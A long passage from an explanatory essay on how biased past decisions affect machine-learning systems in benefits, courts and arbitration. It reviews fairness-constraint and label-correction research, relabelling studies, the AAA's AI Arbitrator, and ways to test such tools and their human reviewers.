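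It is hard to tell whether the method helps with records about real people. On data about American defendants, the method reduced a measure of unequal prediction rates from 0.20 to 0.02, while disagreement with the recorded labels rose from 31.5% to 35.4%. The extra disagreements could be new mistakes or corrections of wrong labels.

### When a fairness constraint finds the best model

Blum and Stangl, who showed how scattered refusals can become a rule against a whole group, also studied a remedy. The developer trains on the biased record but considers only models that satisfy equal opportunity, meaning that they approve the same share of previously approved applicants in each group. Under certain conditions, the one among these models that best matches the record also makes the fewest mistakes about who deserves approval.

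The conditions are strict. The best classifier must grant the same share of claims in both groups and be wrong equally often in both, with its errors spread evenly across the files. Officials must have labelled A's claims correctly and refused each deserving B claimant with the same probability v, whatever the file contains. Let r be B's share of all claims and η the share of cases that the best classifier gets wrong. If no files are missing, Blum and Stangl's requirement simplifies to

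rv < (1 − 2η) / (2(1 − η)).

Without the constraint, v itself must be less than the right-hand side. The constraint therefore helps most when B is a small part of the data. The table assumes that the best classifier is wrong in a third of cases.

| B's share of all claims | Bias that ordinary training can tolerate | Bias that training with equal opportunity can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| One half | v below 25% | v below 50% |
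| One third | v below 25% | v below 75% |
| One quarter | v below 25% | Any v below 100% |

The remedy works because officials refused deserving people at random, so the ones they approved are a representative sample of everyone who deserved approval. The best classifier therefore still satisfies equal opportunity when the developer checks it against the biased record. A model that refuses everyone in B can satisfy equal opportunity only by refusing everyone in A too, and it would then disagree with many of A's accurate labels.

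If the refusals follow a pattern, the remedy can fail completely. Suppose officials refused every B claimant who had a physiotherapist's letter and decided all other claims correctly. The B claimants whose claims they granted all had doctors' letters, so they don't represent all the B claimants who deserved to succeed. A model that copies the officials satisfies equal opportunity and agrees with every recorded decision, so the developer would choose it.

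Missing files can also make the groups' grant rates differ even when every decision is correct. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 claims, 500 of them deserving, but half of B's deserving claims are missing from the files. A program that decides every remaining claim correctly will grant half of A's claims and only a third of B's (250 of 750). Forcing it to equalize the rates would make it decide some claims wrongly.

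Two kinds of error can also cancel out in the grant rate. In an example adapted from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of each group deserves a grant, which is 300 of the 1,200 people in B. The office has lost the files of 600 undeserving B claimants and wrongly refused 150 deserving ones. The remaining 600 files contain 150 grants, or 25%, the same rate as in A. Reweighting the data to equalize grant rates would therefore change nothing. Requiring equal opportunity would still lead to the best classifier here if the refusals were random.

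### What a dataset can rule out

A dataset can contradict some explanations of bias. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) consider two assumptions about what a fair record would look like: that men and women succeed at the same rate overall, or that men and women with the same qualifications do. They combine each assumption with two ways bias could distort the record, by changing some labels or by removing some people. The chance that a label is changed or a person is removed depends only on the person's sex and true label.

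One of their invented datasets contains candidates with different degrees.

| Highest degree | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| Total | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

Suppose men and women deserved to succeed at the same overall rate, and bias then changed some labels. No man with only a bachelor's degree succeeded, and every man with a doctorate did. If bias had changed men's labels regardless of degree, there should be exceptions in both groups. The men's labels must therefore be correct (unless bias reversed every one of them), so 71% of men deserved to succeed.

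Two-thirds of women with doctorates succeeded, so bias can't have caused more than a third of deserving women to be rejected. The 10 women who succeeded are then at least two-thirds of the deserving women, which means that at most 15 of the 37 women, or 41%, deserved to succeed. The data contradict this explanation because 41% is well below 71%.

The data are consistent with a different explanation. If men and women with the same degree were equally deserving, and the selectors rejected a third of the deserving women, each acceptance rate for women would be two-thirds of the rate for men. The table shows this pattern, with rates of 0% for both sexes, 50% for women against 75% for men, and 67% for women against 100% for men.

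A second dataset gives the opposite result. Men's acceptance rates for the three degrees are one-third, two-thirds and two-thirds, while women's are one-third, one-third and two-thirds. Women do worse than men only among people with master's degrees, which can't happen if equally qualified people are equally deserving and labels were changed without regard to degree. But the data could come from men and women having the same true overall rate, with some labels changed. That rate could then be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds.

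| Explanation | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates overall, some labels changed | Ruled out | Possible |
| Equal rates for the same degree, some labels changed | Possible | Ruled out |
| Equal rates overall, some people missing | Possible | Possible |
| Equal rates for the same degree, some people missing | Ruled out | Ruled out |

No dataset can rule out the third explanation, because some pattern of people missing from the data can always account for unequal rates. These tests also treat the proportions in the data as exact, although a few chance results could easily produce the pattern among the nine women with doctorates. They don't cover bias from officials who penalize something in the file, such as a physiotherapist's letter, because that bias depends on more than a person's group and true label.

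An explanation that passes the test may still be false. The first dataset could be accurate if the women with doctorates in it happened to be less suitable candidates.

### Why a repair needs outside information

If officials granted 400 claims in B, all from deserving claimants, and refused a share v of the deserving claimants there, then 400/(1 − v) claimants in B deserved a grant.

| Share of deserving B claimants refused (v) | B claimants who deserved a grant | Wrongly refused |
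|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 0 |
| 10% | 444 | 44 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |
| 30% | 571 | 171 |

The record shows the same 400 grants and 600 refusals in every row, so a developer who wants to correct it needs a premise from outside the record to choose a row. Jiang and Nachum take that premise from a fairness measure.

*FAIRLABEL* (Sengamedu and Pham, 2023) uses decisions about the majority as the standard for the minority. Its program trains a model on the majority's cases and applies it to the minority's. Where the record shows a refusal but the model predicts a grant, the program changes the label to a grant. An optional second stage changes some of the majority's grants to refusals.

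This can fail badly when files are unclear. A model trained on A's ambiguous medical reports predicts a grant for all of them, because officials granted 60 out of 100. It would change all 52 refusals into grants if applied to B, although only 12 of those people deserved one. Sengamedu and Pham suggest adjusting the model's threshold to bring the groups' grant rates closer together, but no threshold can separate people whose files are identical.

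Sengamedu and Pham call label correction "inherently ill-posed" because nobody has the unbiased labels. They report that their corrections were right 86.7% of the time on artificial data to which they had added the bias themselves, against 71.9% for a simpler method. On real data they could report only that the groups' rates became more equal, which would also happen if many of the changes were wrong.

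Newer methods have the same limitation. *GFLC* (2025) uses a graph to correct labels, and aims to improve the trade-off between performance and equal rates across groups. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) relies on the developer to specify what the labelling errors depend on. One test was to recognise whether a person in a photograph had a slightly open mouth. Training on cleaned labels improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 10.18%. The method achieved part of that improvement without the cleaned labels, by assuming that the errors were related to smiling, high cheekbones and blurry images.

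Sometimes a developer knows neither the true labels nor the form of the bias, and most benefit offices are in this position. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), a paper on programs that mark out objects in images, calls mitigating bias in this situation "a crucial unmet need".

### Reporting a range

In a sensitivity analysis, the developer sets a limit on how biased the officials might have been and calculates every result consistent with it, rather than choosing a single row of the table. If officials refused at most 30% of deserving B claimants, a model that copies their decisions would wrongly refuse between 0 and 171 people and grant between 70% and 100% of deserving claims in B. The limit is still an assumption, but it is easier to defend than an exact figure.

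*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this method. A developer draws a diagram of what influences the labels, sets a limit on how strong the suspected bias could be and adds anything else they know. A computer then finds bounds on the fairness measure. The developer needs only each person's group, recorded label and prediction, not the individual files.

Fawkes and colleagues applied the method to 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use. They considered three problems: labels that are poor proxies for what matters, people missing from the data, and other policies that affect the outcome. An example of the third is a bank charging one group higher interest, which makes people in that group more likely to default. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

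Even realistic amounts of bias could make the range for a fairness measure too wide to be useful. Statistical parity, which compares grant rates without using the recorded labels, was the most robust measure, and measures of how often a model's positive predictions are correct were the least robust.

A developer who knows a lot about how the labels arose can use that knowledge to make better predictions. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) builds it into a statistical model of how the label relates to the truth. With strong prior information, this approach improves accuracy and can make predictions fairer. When there is little prior information, the model shows how much the predictions depend on what the developer doesn't know, and heavy dependence may be a reason not to use the labels at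 all.

### Asking people for new labels

An office could pay people to label the cases again instead of repairing the old decisions. It might ask them whether a claimant meets the rule, or ask only about the facts and let a computer apply the rule. The two approaches can give different answers, though asking only about facts seems more objective.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented codes, each of which banned anything with at least one of three features.

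| Setting | What people judged | Banned features |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photographs of outfits | High skin exposure; text or graphics; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meal | Photographs of school meals | High sugar; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pet | Photographs of dogs for an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
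| Comment | Posts on an online forum | Negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion; threats; obscene language |

Each setting had 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people labelled each item under each condition. In the factual condition, people who had not seen the rule said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a person found any of them. In the rule condition, other people read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then chose the features that justified their answer.

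People found violations more often under the factual questions, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 points for clothing and comments. They also reported 11 of the 12 features more often when they hadn't seen the rule. If judging a violation only meant finding the features, the two conditions should have produced the same results.

The size of the gap varied widely between items. The two conditions gave significantly different results for 3.5% of the comments but 37.8% of the meals. The figure was 63.3% for meals on which at least a fifth of the factual labellers disagreed with the rest.

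Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether people who saw the rule answered differently just because they had more context. "High skin exposure", for example, could mean one thing for an office and another for a party. The researchers gave another group the factual questions and told them the purpose, such as deciding whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". This group's answers still differed significantly from those of the people who judged violations. For meals and pets, adding the purpose made no significant difference to the factual answers. In smaller checks, it didn't matter whether people judged the violation before or after the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

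The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against new judgments about whether items broke the rule. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate in all four settings and more likely to report violations where people had found none. They lost about as much accuracy as they would from corrupting 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For comments, switching a small language model to rule labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model improved it by only 2.1%.

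This is good evidence that developers should ask labellers the question they want the model to answer, but it doesn't show that the rule labels were right. Balagopalan and colleagues measured accuracy against those labels, so a model trained on the same kind of label had an advantage. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong judgment could harm someone. This may be wise in a close case, but it could also mean that people weren't applying the rule as written. The study has no separate list of correct answers to check the labels against.

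The labellers were also online workers in the United States and Canada, not trained officials, and many of the features they labelled were matters of degree. In a benefit office, an official might hesitate to write "does not qualify" about a person whom a doctor would readily describe as able to walk 50 metres, though watching the person try to walk that far is more useful than either answer.

### Keeping disagreement

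New labels can at least show where people disagree. If 11 of 20 labellers find a violation in one photograph and all 20 find one in another, a majority vote gives both the same label. Balagopalan and colleagues trained their models on the 20 separate answers, so the models could learn that a case like the first was contested. Steging and Zbiegień (2025) similarly used the share of judges' votes at the European Court of Human Rights as a label.

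How to handle disagreement depends on its cause. Balagopalan and colleagues discuss work by Röttger and others that distinguishes between collecting a range of personal beliefs and asking everyone to apply one set of guidelines. Applying a statute is closer to following guidelines. If 11 of 20 officials would refuse a claim, the law may be unclear, the evidence may be thin, or some officials may have misread the statute. The 11–9 split is worth keeping because the office can use it to choose which claims to investigate, but it doesn't mean the claimant is 45% entitled to the benefit.

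A label that all 20 people agree on may also be wrong, because they may share a prejudice. An office can reduce some of this risk by controlling what labellers see. St George's, for example, could have had several people regrade old application forms with the names and birthplaces hidden. Balagopalan and colleagues similarly recommend collecting judgments under conditions designed to limit bias, and accept that this costs much more than reusing old decisions.

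### Relying on experts when they agree

A cheaper option is to keep the old decisions only where experts agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to an American child abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports need an investigation. Existing models predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from home, but a child can be at serious risk and get help without being removed.

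Usually only one worker decides each report, so there is no direct record of whether workers would agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues train a model to predict the workers' decisions and select the cases it predicts with high confidence, for example at least 95%. But decisions could also be predictable because one worker handles all the reports of a certain kind. They therefore calculate how much each prediction would change if one worker's cases counted slightly more, and remove cases whose predictions depend on only a few workers.

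The new label is the experts' usual decision for the remaining cases and the observed outcome for all others. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that if the experts' decisions are at least as reliable as the outcomes in the cases where experts agree, the combined labels are at least as close to the truth as the outcomes alone. In the hotline data, the combined labels significantly improved precision for high-risk cases that the original label had missed. They also cover reports that workers consistently dismissed, whose outcomes nobody observed.

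The proof assumes that agreement is a sign of correctness, which De-Arteaga and colleagues say the data can't test. Their method filters out weaker shared biases, but the strongest ones are the most likely to pass. If officials grant 80% of clearly deserving claims from B, their decisions are not consistent enough to become labels at a 95% threshold. But if they refuse every claim with a physiotherapist's letter, the method treats those refusals as expert knowledge.

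De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing the groups' rates of favourable decisions as a warning sign, but accept that this comparison can't settle whether the experts are biased. A benefit office faces a further difficulty because it has no later outcome to use when its officials disagree.

### Testing what a label measures

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that developers should check their labels with the methods social scientists use to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. They distinguish reliability, which means getting similar results from similar inputs, from validity, which means measuring the right thing.

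A label can be unreliable simply because of the date on which measurement starts. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income over a period that began when the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefits. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have found the problem by checking whether a person's measured income changed with the starting date.

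Showing that a measure is valid takes several kinds of evidence. The table applies the tests that Jacobs and Wallach describe to an office that wants to use "granted" and "refused" to measure whether people can walk 50 metres.

| Test | What the office could ask |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the decisions look plausible to someone who has met the claimants? |
| Content validity | Do the decisions reflect walking ability and nothing else? |
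| Convergent validity | Do the decisions agree with a sound independent measure, such as a supervised walk? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the decisions vary with things that should not matter, such as who signed the letter? |
| Predictive validity | Do the decisions predict related facts, such as who later needs a wheelchair? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the decisions fit what doctors already know, such as that walking problems increase with age? |
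| Consequences | What happens to people when the office relies on these decisions? |

Checking the decisions against an independent measure is the most useful of these tests, but only if that measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach warn that a score for predicting reoffending may agree closely with other scores only because they all use arrests. Similarly, comparing two benefit offices would reveal nothing if both refused physiotherapists' letters.

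A few good measurements can supply the information that repair methods lack. Suppose the office picks 200 of the 600 refused B claimants at random, asks each to attempt a supervised walk and finds that 33 can't manage 50 metres. It can then estimate that it wrongly refused about 100 of the 600, with a likely range of roughly 70 to 130. If the 400 grants were correct, officials refused between 15% and 25% of the deserving claimants in B. The office could use that range in a sensitivity analysis, and the 33 people would have grounds to ask for their benefit.

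## How should a court or tribunal use a system trained on past decisions?

In arbitration, two sides agree to let a private arbitrator settle their dispute instead of a court. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, normally binds them both. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation, began offering the AI Arbitrator, a program that drafts awards in small construction disputes. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first AI arbitrator that a major arbitral institution has offered for deciding outcomes.

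According to *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. The association says the program learned from arbitrators' reasoning, which gives it more information than results marked only "granted" or "refused". But the awards are still past decisions, and the reasoning in them can be wrong.

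### From filing to award

Suppose a tiler claims $18,000 from a contractor, who refuses to pay because some of the tiles cracked. They can use the program only if both agree and the case needs no witnesses. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) puts the limit on claims at $25,000 in May 2026.

The tiler uploads a statement of his position, his evidence and any legal sources he relies on. The contractor responds in the same way, and further replies may follow. The AAA assigns a human arbitrator, and either side can object to the choice. The table combines accounts of the later steps from the National Law Review and the AAA's product page, *AI Arbitrator*.

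| Stage | What the program writes | What the parties see | What the arbitrator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Descriptions of claims, evidence and legal sources | Everything, and they can correct it | Not yet involved |
| Summary | A case summary, a timeline and a list of issues | Everything, and they can comment | Reads the summary and the comments |
| Analysis | An analysis of each key issue | Nothing | Edits the issues, then gives feedback on the analysis |
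| Award | A draft award | Only the final version | Revises, signs and issues it |

This lets the parties catch mistakes in the summaries, but not necessarily in the program's analysis. If the summary leaves out the tiler's e-mail warning that the floor was damp, he can point this out. If the analysis treats the e-mail as too late to matter, he won't find out unless that reasoning appears in the final award. The AAA says its platform "is not a black box" because parties check the summaries, which is a fair description only of the summary stage.

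The parties don't see the system's draft, just as they don't see the arbitrator's own draft in an ordinary arbitration. But the system's draft may influence the result because it exists before the arbitrator has settled on one, while an ordinary draft records what the arbitrator thinks.

The contractor might also stop responding. According to a January 2026 update to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the platform then flags what is missing so the arbitrator can decide how the case should proceed.

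### The published evidence

In the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the association's president, Bridget McCormack, said that the tool was "setting a new standard for fairness, efficiency, and trust". The association gives figures only for efficiency. By its account, the tool saves 20–25% in time and 35% or more in cost.

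Even those figures need care. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave them in October 2025, before the launch, as results of early testing. The product page now presents them as early results from the tool. Yet the tool had not produced its first award as of March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The AAA also told Bloomberg Government that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75 (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026). Those ranges imply a saving of between 25% and 60%, which hardly fits the other estimate.

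The American Arbitration Association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of slides from February, has the fullest statement on the quality of the drafts. The AAA evaluated the program against completed cases before launch, and its benchmark is "human parity", not "theoretical perfection". The slides don't give the results or explain what counts as matching a completed case, which is less obvious for a sum of money than for a yes-or-no decision. If an arbitrator awarded the tiler $12,000 and the program drafts an award of $14,000, they agree about who won, but the draft doesn't count as a match if it has to come within 10% of the arbitrator's amount.

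Lawyers outside the AAA have asked for more information. Brauer (2026), in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, wants to know which awards the AAA used, who won them and whether this biases the program. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether the human reviewer confirmed or overturned the program's decision in each case. The AAA could answer these questions without identifying anyone.

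The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has meanwhile widened the tool's use, and its product page now offers it for commercial cases as well as construction. The AAA's *Release Notes* for July 2026 limit the tool to claims for money and exclude binding arbitration in California. In May 2026 the National Law Review expected disputes between insurers and health-care providers to come next, and according to Bloomberg Government, the AAA expects to reach consumer and employment disputes eventually. The tool needs a separate test in each new field, since a program that handles disputes over cracked tiles well may handle disputes over unpaid software licences badly.

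Consent to having the program decide a dispute would mean less from a customer or a new employee, who might accept it in a standard contract without noticing the clause, than from two builders who make a real choice to use it after falling out.

In March 2026 the AAA added a Resolution Simulator, which lets one party upload its side of a construction dispute and receive a non-binding decision. It uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator, and parties can use it to see how an arbitrator may rule (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The same method therefore produces both forecasts and draft decisions, although a good forecast has to anticipate bad habits of arbitrators that a good decision should not repeat.

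### Judges in China and welfare applicants in Amsterdam

Some Chinese courts use past decisions to check judges' decisions rather than to draft them. Courts in Jiangsu province introduced a platform to warn of "same case, different judgment". It compares a judge's proposed decision with those in similar cases and flags large differences for senior judges to review. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021), a study of AI in the Chinese courts, found that the courts' data were incomplete and many of the algorithms were untested.

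An alert of this kind measures distance from earlier decisions, so its value depends on how good those decisions were. In the earlier example, judges gave robbers from one district 12, 14 or 16 years when anything above 12 was disproportionate. A sentence of 10 years for the next robber from that district will trigger an alert, but a sentence of 14 will not. The alert could still be useful if the senior judge uses it to ask which sentence was right, but it does harm if judges learn to avoid alerts.

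China's national rules leave some room for the better use. Since 2020, if a party cites one of the Supreme People's Court's official guiding cases, the judge must say in the judgment whether the case applies and why. In 2022 the same court told judges that AI output is only for reference and that they remain responsible for their decisions. But a judge can't learn from either rule how risky it is to ignore an alert that a superior can also see.

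Amsterdam tried to build a fair system for screening welfare applications and then abandoned it, as MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The system, Smart Check, flagged applications for officials to check for possible errors or fraud. The city trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers narrowed this gap by giving some training cases more weight.

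In 2023 Amsterdam tried the program on new applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city ended the project. A repair that works on old applications may fail on new ones, and Amsterdam discovered this because it ran a limited trial and compared the groups again. That comparison still relied on officials' findings about who deserved investigation.

### Testing for more than agreement

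Suppose a tribunal runs a program on 1,000 completed cases, and the program matches the original decision in 950. To find out how often the program is right, the tribunal could ask a panel of experienced judges to decide some of the cases again without seeing the original decision or the program's output.

If the panel reviewed only the 50 mismatches, it would miss mistakes that the program and the original decisions share. Say the panel agrees with the program in 30 of the mismatches and with the original decision in 20. The tribunal also picks 100 of the 950 matching cases at random, and the panel rejects the shared answer in 8. That suggests about 76 shared mistakes among all 950.

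| Cases | Number | Program wrong, according to the panel | Original decision wrong, according to the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and original differ | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Program and original match | 950 | about 76 | about 76 |
| All | 1,000 | about 96 | about 106 |

Most of the program's mistakes are in cases that an agreement test counts as successes, so checking only the mismatches would have missed them. The estimate of 76 such mistakes is rough, since a sample of 100 is consistent with anything from about 40 to 140.

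The panel should work from what the parties submitted, not from the original judge's account of the facts. Even then, blind re-decision can't reveal a mistake that the panel shares with the original judges, such as a distrust of physiotherapists' letters. Asking the panel for reasons helps, because someone else can then check them against the statute.

Appeal rulings provide a standard with legal authority, which a panel lacks, but they don't cover refusals that nobody challenged. This test is almost unavailable in American arbitration, where a plainly wrong award can survive in court. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that courts can set an award aside only if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or showed bias, and that they generally can't examine the reasoning.

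A tribunal can test for discrimination by changing only a protected trait in a file and running the program again, as Collier did at St George's by entering one applicant twice. A program built on a language model may give different answers to the same file, so the tribunal also needs to measure how often that happens. Suppose it runs 1,000 unchanged files twice and the result differs in 30. It then changes the claimant's first name from a man's to a woman's, and the result differs in 50 files, of which 35 change from winning to losing and 15 from losing to winning. Random variation should produce roughly equal numbers in each direction, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would happen by chance less than one time in fifty.

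A difference in the results is strong evidence that the name matters. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the program works properly, since other details in the file may still reveal a person's sex or background, and the program may be wrong for reasons unrelated to either.

A program can also perform well overall but poorly in the cases where people most need a careful decision. The invented figures below describe a program that has reached "human parity".

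| | Right in 900 routine cases | Right in 100 contested cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human arbitrators | 873 (97%) | 77 (77%) | 950 (95%) |
| Program | 891 (99%) | 59 (59%) | 950 (95%) |

The program gets 41 contested cases wrong and the arbitrators get 23 wrong. A tribunal with these results could sensibly use the program for routine cases but not contested ones, if it can tell them apart beforehand. The tribunal might count a case as contested if two people who read the file blind reach different results, or if the parties' documents contradict each other on a point that matters. It should settle the definition before looking at the program's answers. It should also report separately on cases in which one side never responded, since the past decisions in those cases are easy to match.

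A tribunal should also compare error rates between groups of people, such as homeowners and the companies they hire in construction cases. According to the AAA's July release notes, the filing process now records whether a party is a homeowner, to support reporting and compliance, so the organisation could begin to make this comparison. It will need many cases. If a panel finds mistakes in 5 of 50 homeowners' awards, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. A higher rate for homeowners would show that errors affect them more often but not why, and equal rates could still both be too high.

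### Reasons, objections and appeals

Even a well-tested program will decide some cases wrongly, and the people affected need a way to challenge those decisions, which is hard to do without reasons. A refused claimant who learns that the office discounted her physiotherapist's letter can reply that the statute has no rule for discounting such letters. If she learns only that the program gave her claim a low score, she can't tell what to dispute.

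Reasons written with AI can be false. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an award because the arbitrator had relied on legal authorities that AI had invented. The court held that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*). This seems to be the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted with AI (Wolters Kluwer, *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*).

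The arbitrator's reasons at least made the problem possible to find, because anyone can look up a citation. A draft that cites real cases and fluently explains the wrong result is harder to catch. A program's written reasons may also not be what produced its answer. It makes sense to treat them like a judge's opinion, asking whether they justify the decision, and then to use the altered-file test to look for influences they don't mention.

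An American court might not have annulled the Quebec award. Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to annul an award under federal arbitration law. That makes it more important for a party to be able to object before the award is final. The AAA could show both sides the program's analysis of the issues and give them a few days to comment. This would take time, and parties might send the arbitrator too many complaints, though for a $25,000 claim the AAA could limit them to a page. A smaller step would be to release the draft along with the final award, so that the tiler can see what the arbitrator changed.

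A public tribunal has less excuse for keeping the analysis private, since the claimant usually didn't choose the process. Its appeals should also go to someone who decides the case afresh, because an appeal body that uses the same program, or its own program trained on the same files, may repeat the mistake.

### Do human reviewers correct the system?

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) relies most on human review. In its June 2026 article *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the association calls the human role "central" and says that the arbitrator remains responsible for the award. Whether human review protects the parties depends on what reviewers do when a draft is wrong.

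Research on other systems has found mixed results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail judges who could override a program's recommendation. When they overrode it, about 90% of the judges made worse decisions than the program would have, measured by defendants' later misconduct, and the other 10% made better ones.

Evidence from the child abuse hotline described earlier is more encouraging. A technical fault caused the system to show call workers wrong risk scores for some reports. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. The workers had other information about the family, and many seem to have used it.

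Ben Green is more pessimistic about human oversight as a general policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for it and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight required. He worries that such policies make flawed systems look safe and let agencies blame the person overseeing the system.

None of this work concerns draft awards. A draft could be harder to resist than a score, because an arbitrator can ignore a score they disagree with but would have to rewrite a ten-page draft. If arbitration costs 35% less because arbitrators spend less time on each case, they also have less time to find mistakes.

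The AAA's process has one advantage, which is that the arbitrator comments on the issues before the program drafts the award, rather than just signing at the end. The July release notes show how easily this can fail. Before that release, one fault let arbitrators move on to the amount of the award without completing the required feedback on the issues, and another let the program use its analysis of the issues before the analysis was complete. The AAA fixed both, but other faults remain open, including one that may make a screen wrongly indicate that the claimant never submitted a position statement. An arbitrator who relies on that screen without opening the documents may not notice the error.

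The AAA says it monitors accuracy partly through arbitrators' edits. An edit rate is hard to interpret by itself. Each row of the table describes a different situation in which arbitrators correct 2% of drafts.

| Drafts with a serious mistake | Share of mistakes that arbitrators catch | Drafts they correct | Final awards still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| 4% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
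| 20% | 10% | 2% | 18% |

To find out which row is correct, the AAA needs to know what share of mistakes arbitrators catch. It already trains them to review AI-generated analyses. It could add drafts with planted mistakes to that training, some obvious and some subtle, and count how many each arbitrator finds. Arbitrators probably check more carefully in training than when they are busy with real cases, so the result would be an upper limit on the share they catch in practice.

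As another check, arbitrators in a random tenth of real cases could write down a provisional result before seeing the program's draft analysis. If they disagree with the program in 15% of cases, while arbitrators who see the draft first change it in only 2%, the draft is influencing the second group. That influence might be good if the program is usually right, so a blind panel would still have to review the disagreements. The check would also take up some of the time the program saves.

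### Whether to automate at all

Some critics think that better tests and review can't fix many of these systems. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines programs that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision on the prediction. It looks closely at eight, including one that predicts reoffending, and finds that the same objections apply to all of them. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. The measured outcome is seldom what people care about, and the training data rarely match the setting where someone uses the program. Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Letting people contest decisions properly also removes much of the efficiency that justified the program.

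They conclude that developers can't easily avoid these problems by redesigning the program, and that those who want to use it must show that it is legitimate. I find this persuasive for the systems they discuss, but it applies only partly to a tool that drafts awards. Whether the tiler did his work properly is a question about the past, with evidence in the file, so the limits on predicting human lives don't matter much. The objection about contestation still applies, and so does the one about training data, especially when the AAA moves from construction to commercial cases. A tool like Smart Check is closer to the systems they discuss, because it estimates which applications will turn out to have something wrong with them before anyone has investigated.

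Arvind Narayanan, one of Wang's co-authors, also argued in a 2022 lecture, *The Limits of the Quantitative Approach to Discrimination*, that people mostly use quantitative measures of fairness to justify the status quo. A statistical study usually starts by assuming that there is no discrimination, and the people who suspect it have to prove otherwise. The data often cover one decision at one point in time, so they miss small disadvantages that add up over a lifetime, and they often come from the organisation under suspicion. A benefit office that publishes equal error rates may end a broader discussion about discrimination by answering only a narrow question.

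Numbers can also help people challenge a system. At St George's, a difference of 18 points persuaded people whom general suspicion had not. Narayanan doesn't deny this, but objects to who chooses the question. A tribunal could partly address his objection by giving claimants' organisations the data and letting them choose some of the tests.

Defenders of automation argue that critics should examine human judges just as closely. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe a study that gave 208 American federal judges the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges unanimously agreed on a prison term in only three of them. A fixed program gives the same result for the same file, provided its developers remove random variation. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that a program can also make discrimination easier to prove, because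 we can examine it and run it again with altered inputs. We can't repeat a case with a judge in the same way, because the judge would remember the first decision.

Delay and cost also cause injustice. McCormack, who was chief justice of Michigan before she led the AAA, points to growing caseloads and the rising cost of litigation. If arbitration would cost the tiler $6,000 and he thinks he has an even chance of recovering $10,000, he will drop the claim. If it cost 35% less, or $3,900, the claim would be worth bringing. For him, the alternative to a program's draft is no decision at all, rather than a decision by a wise judge with plenty of time.

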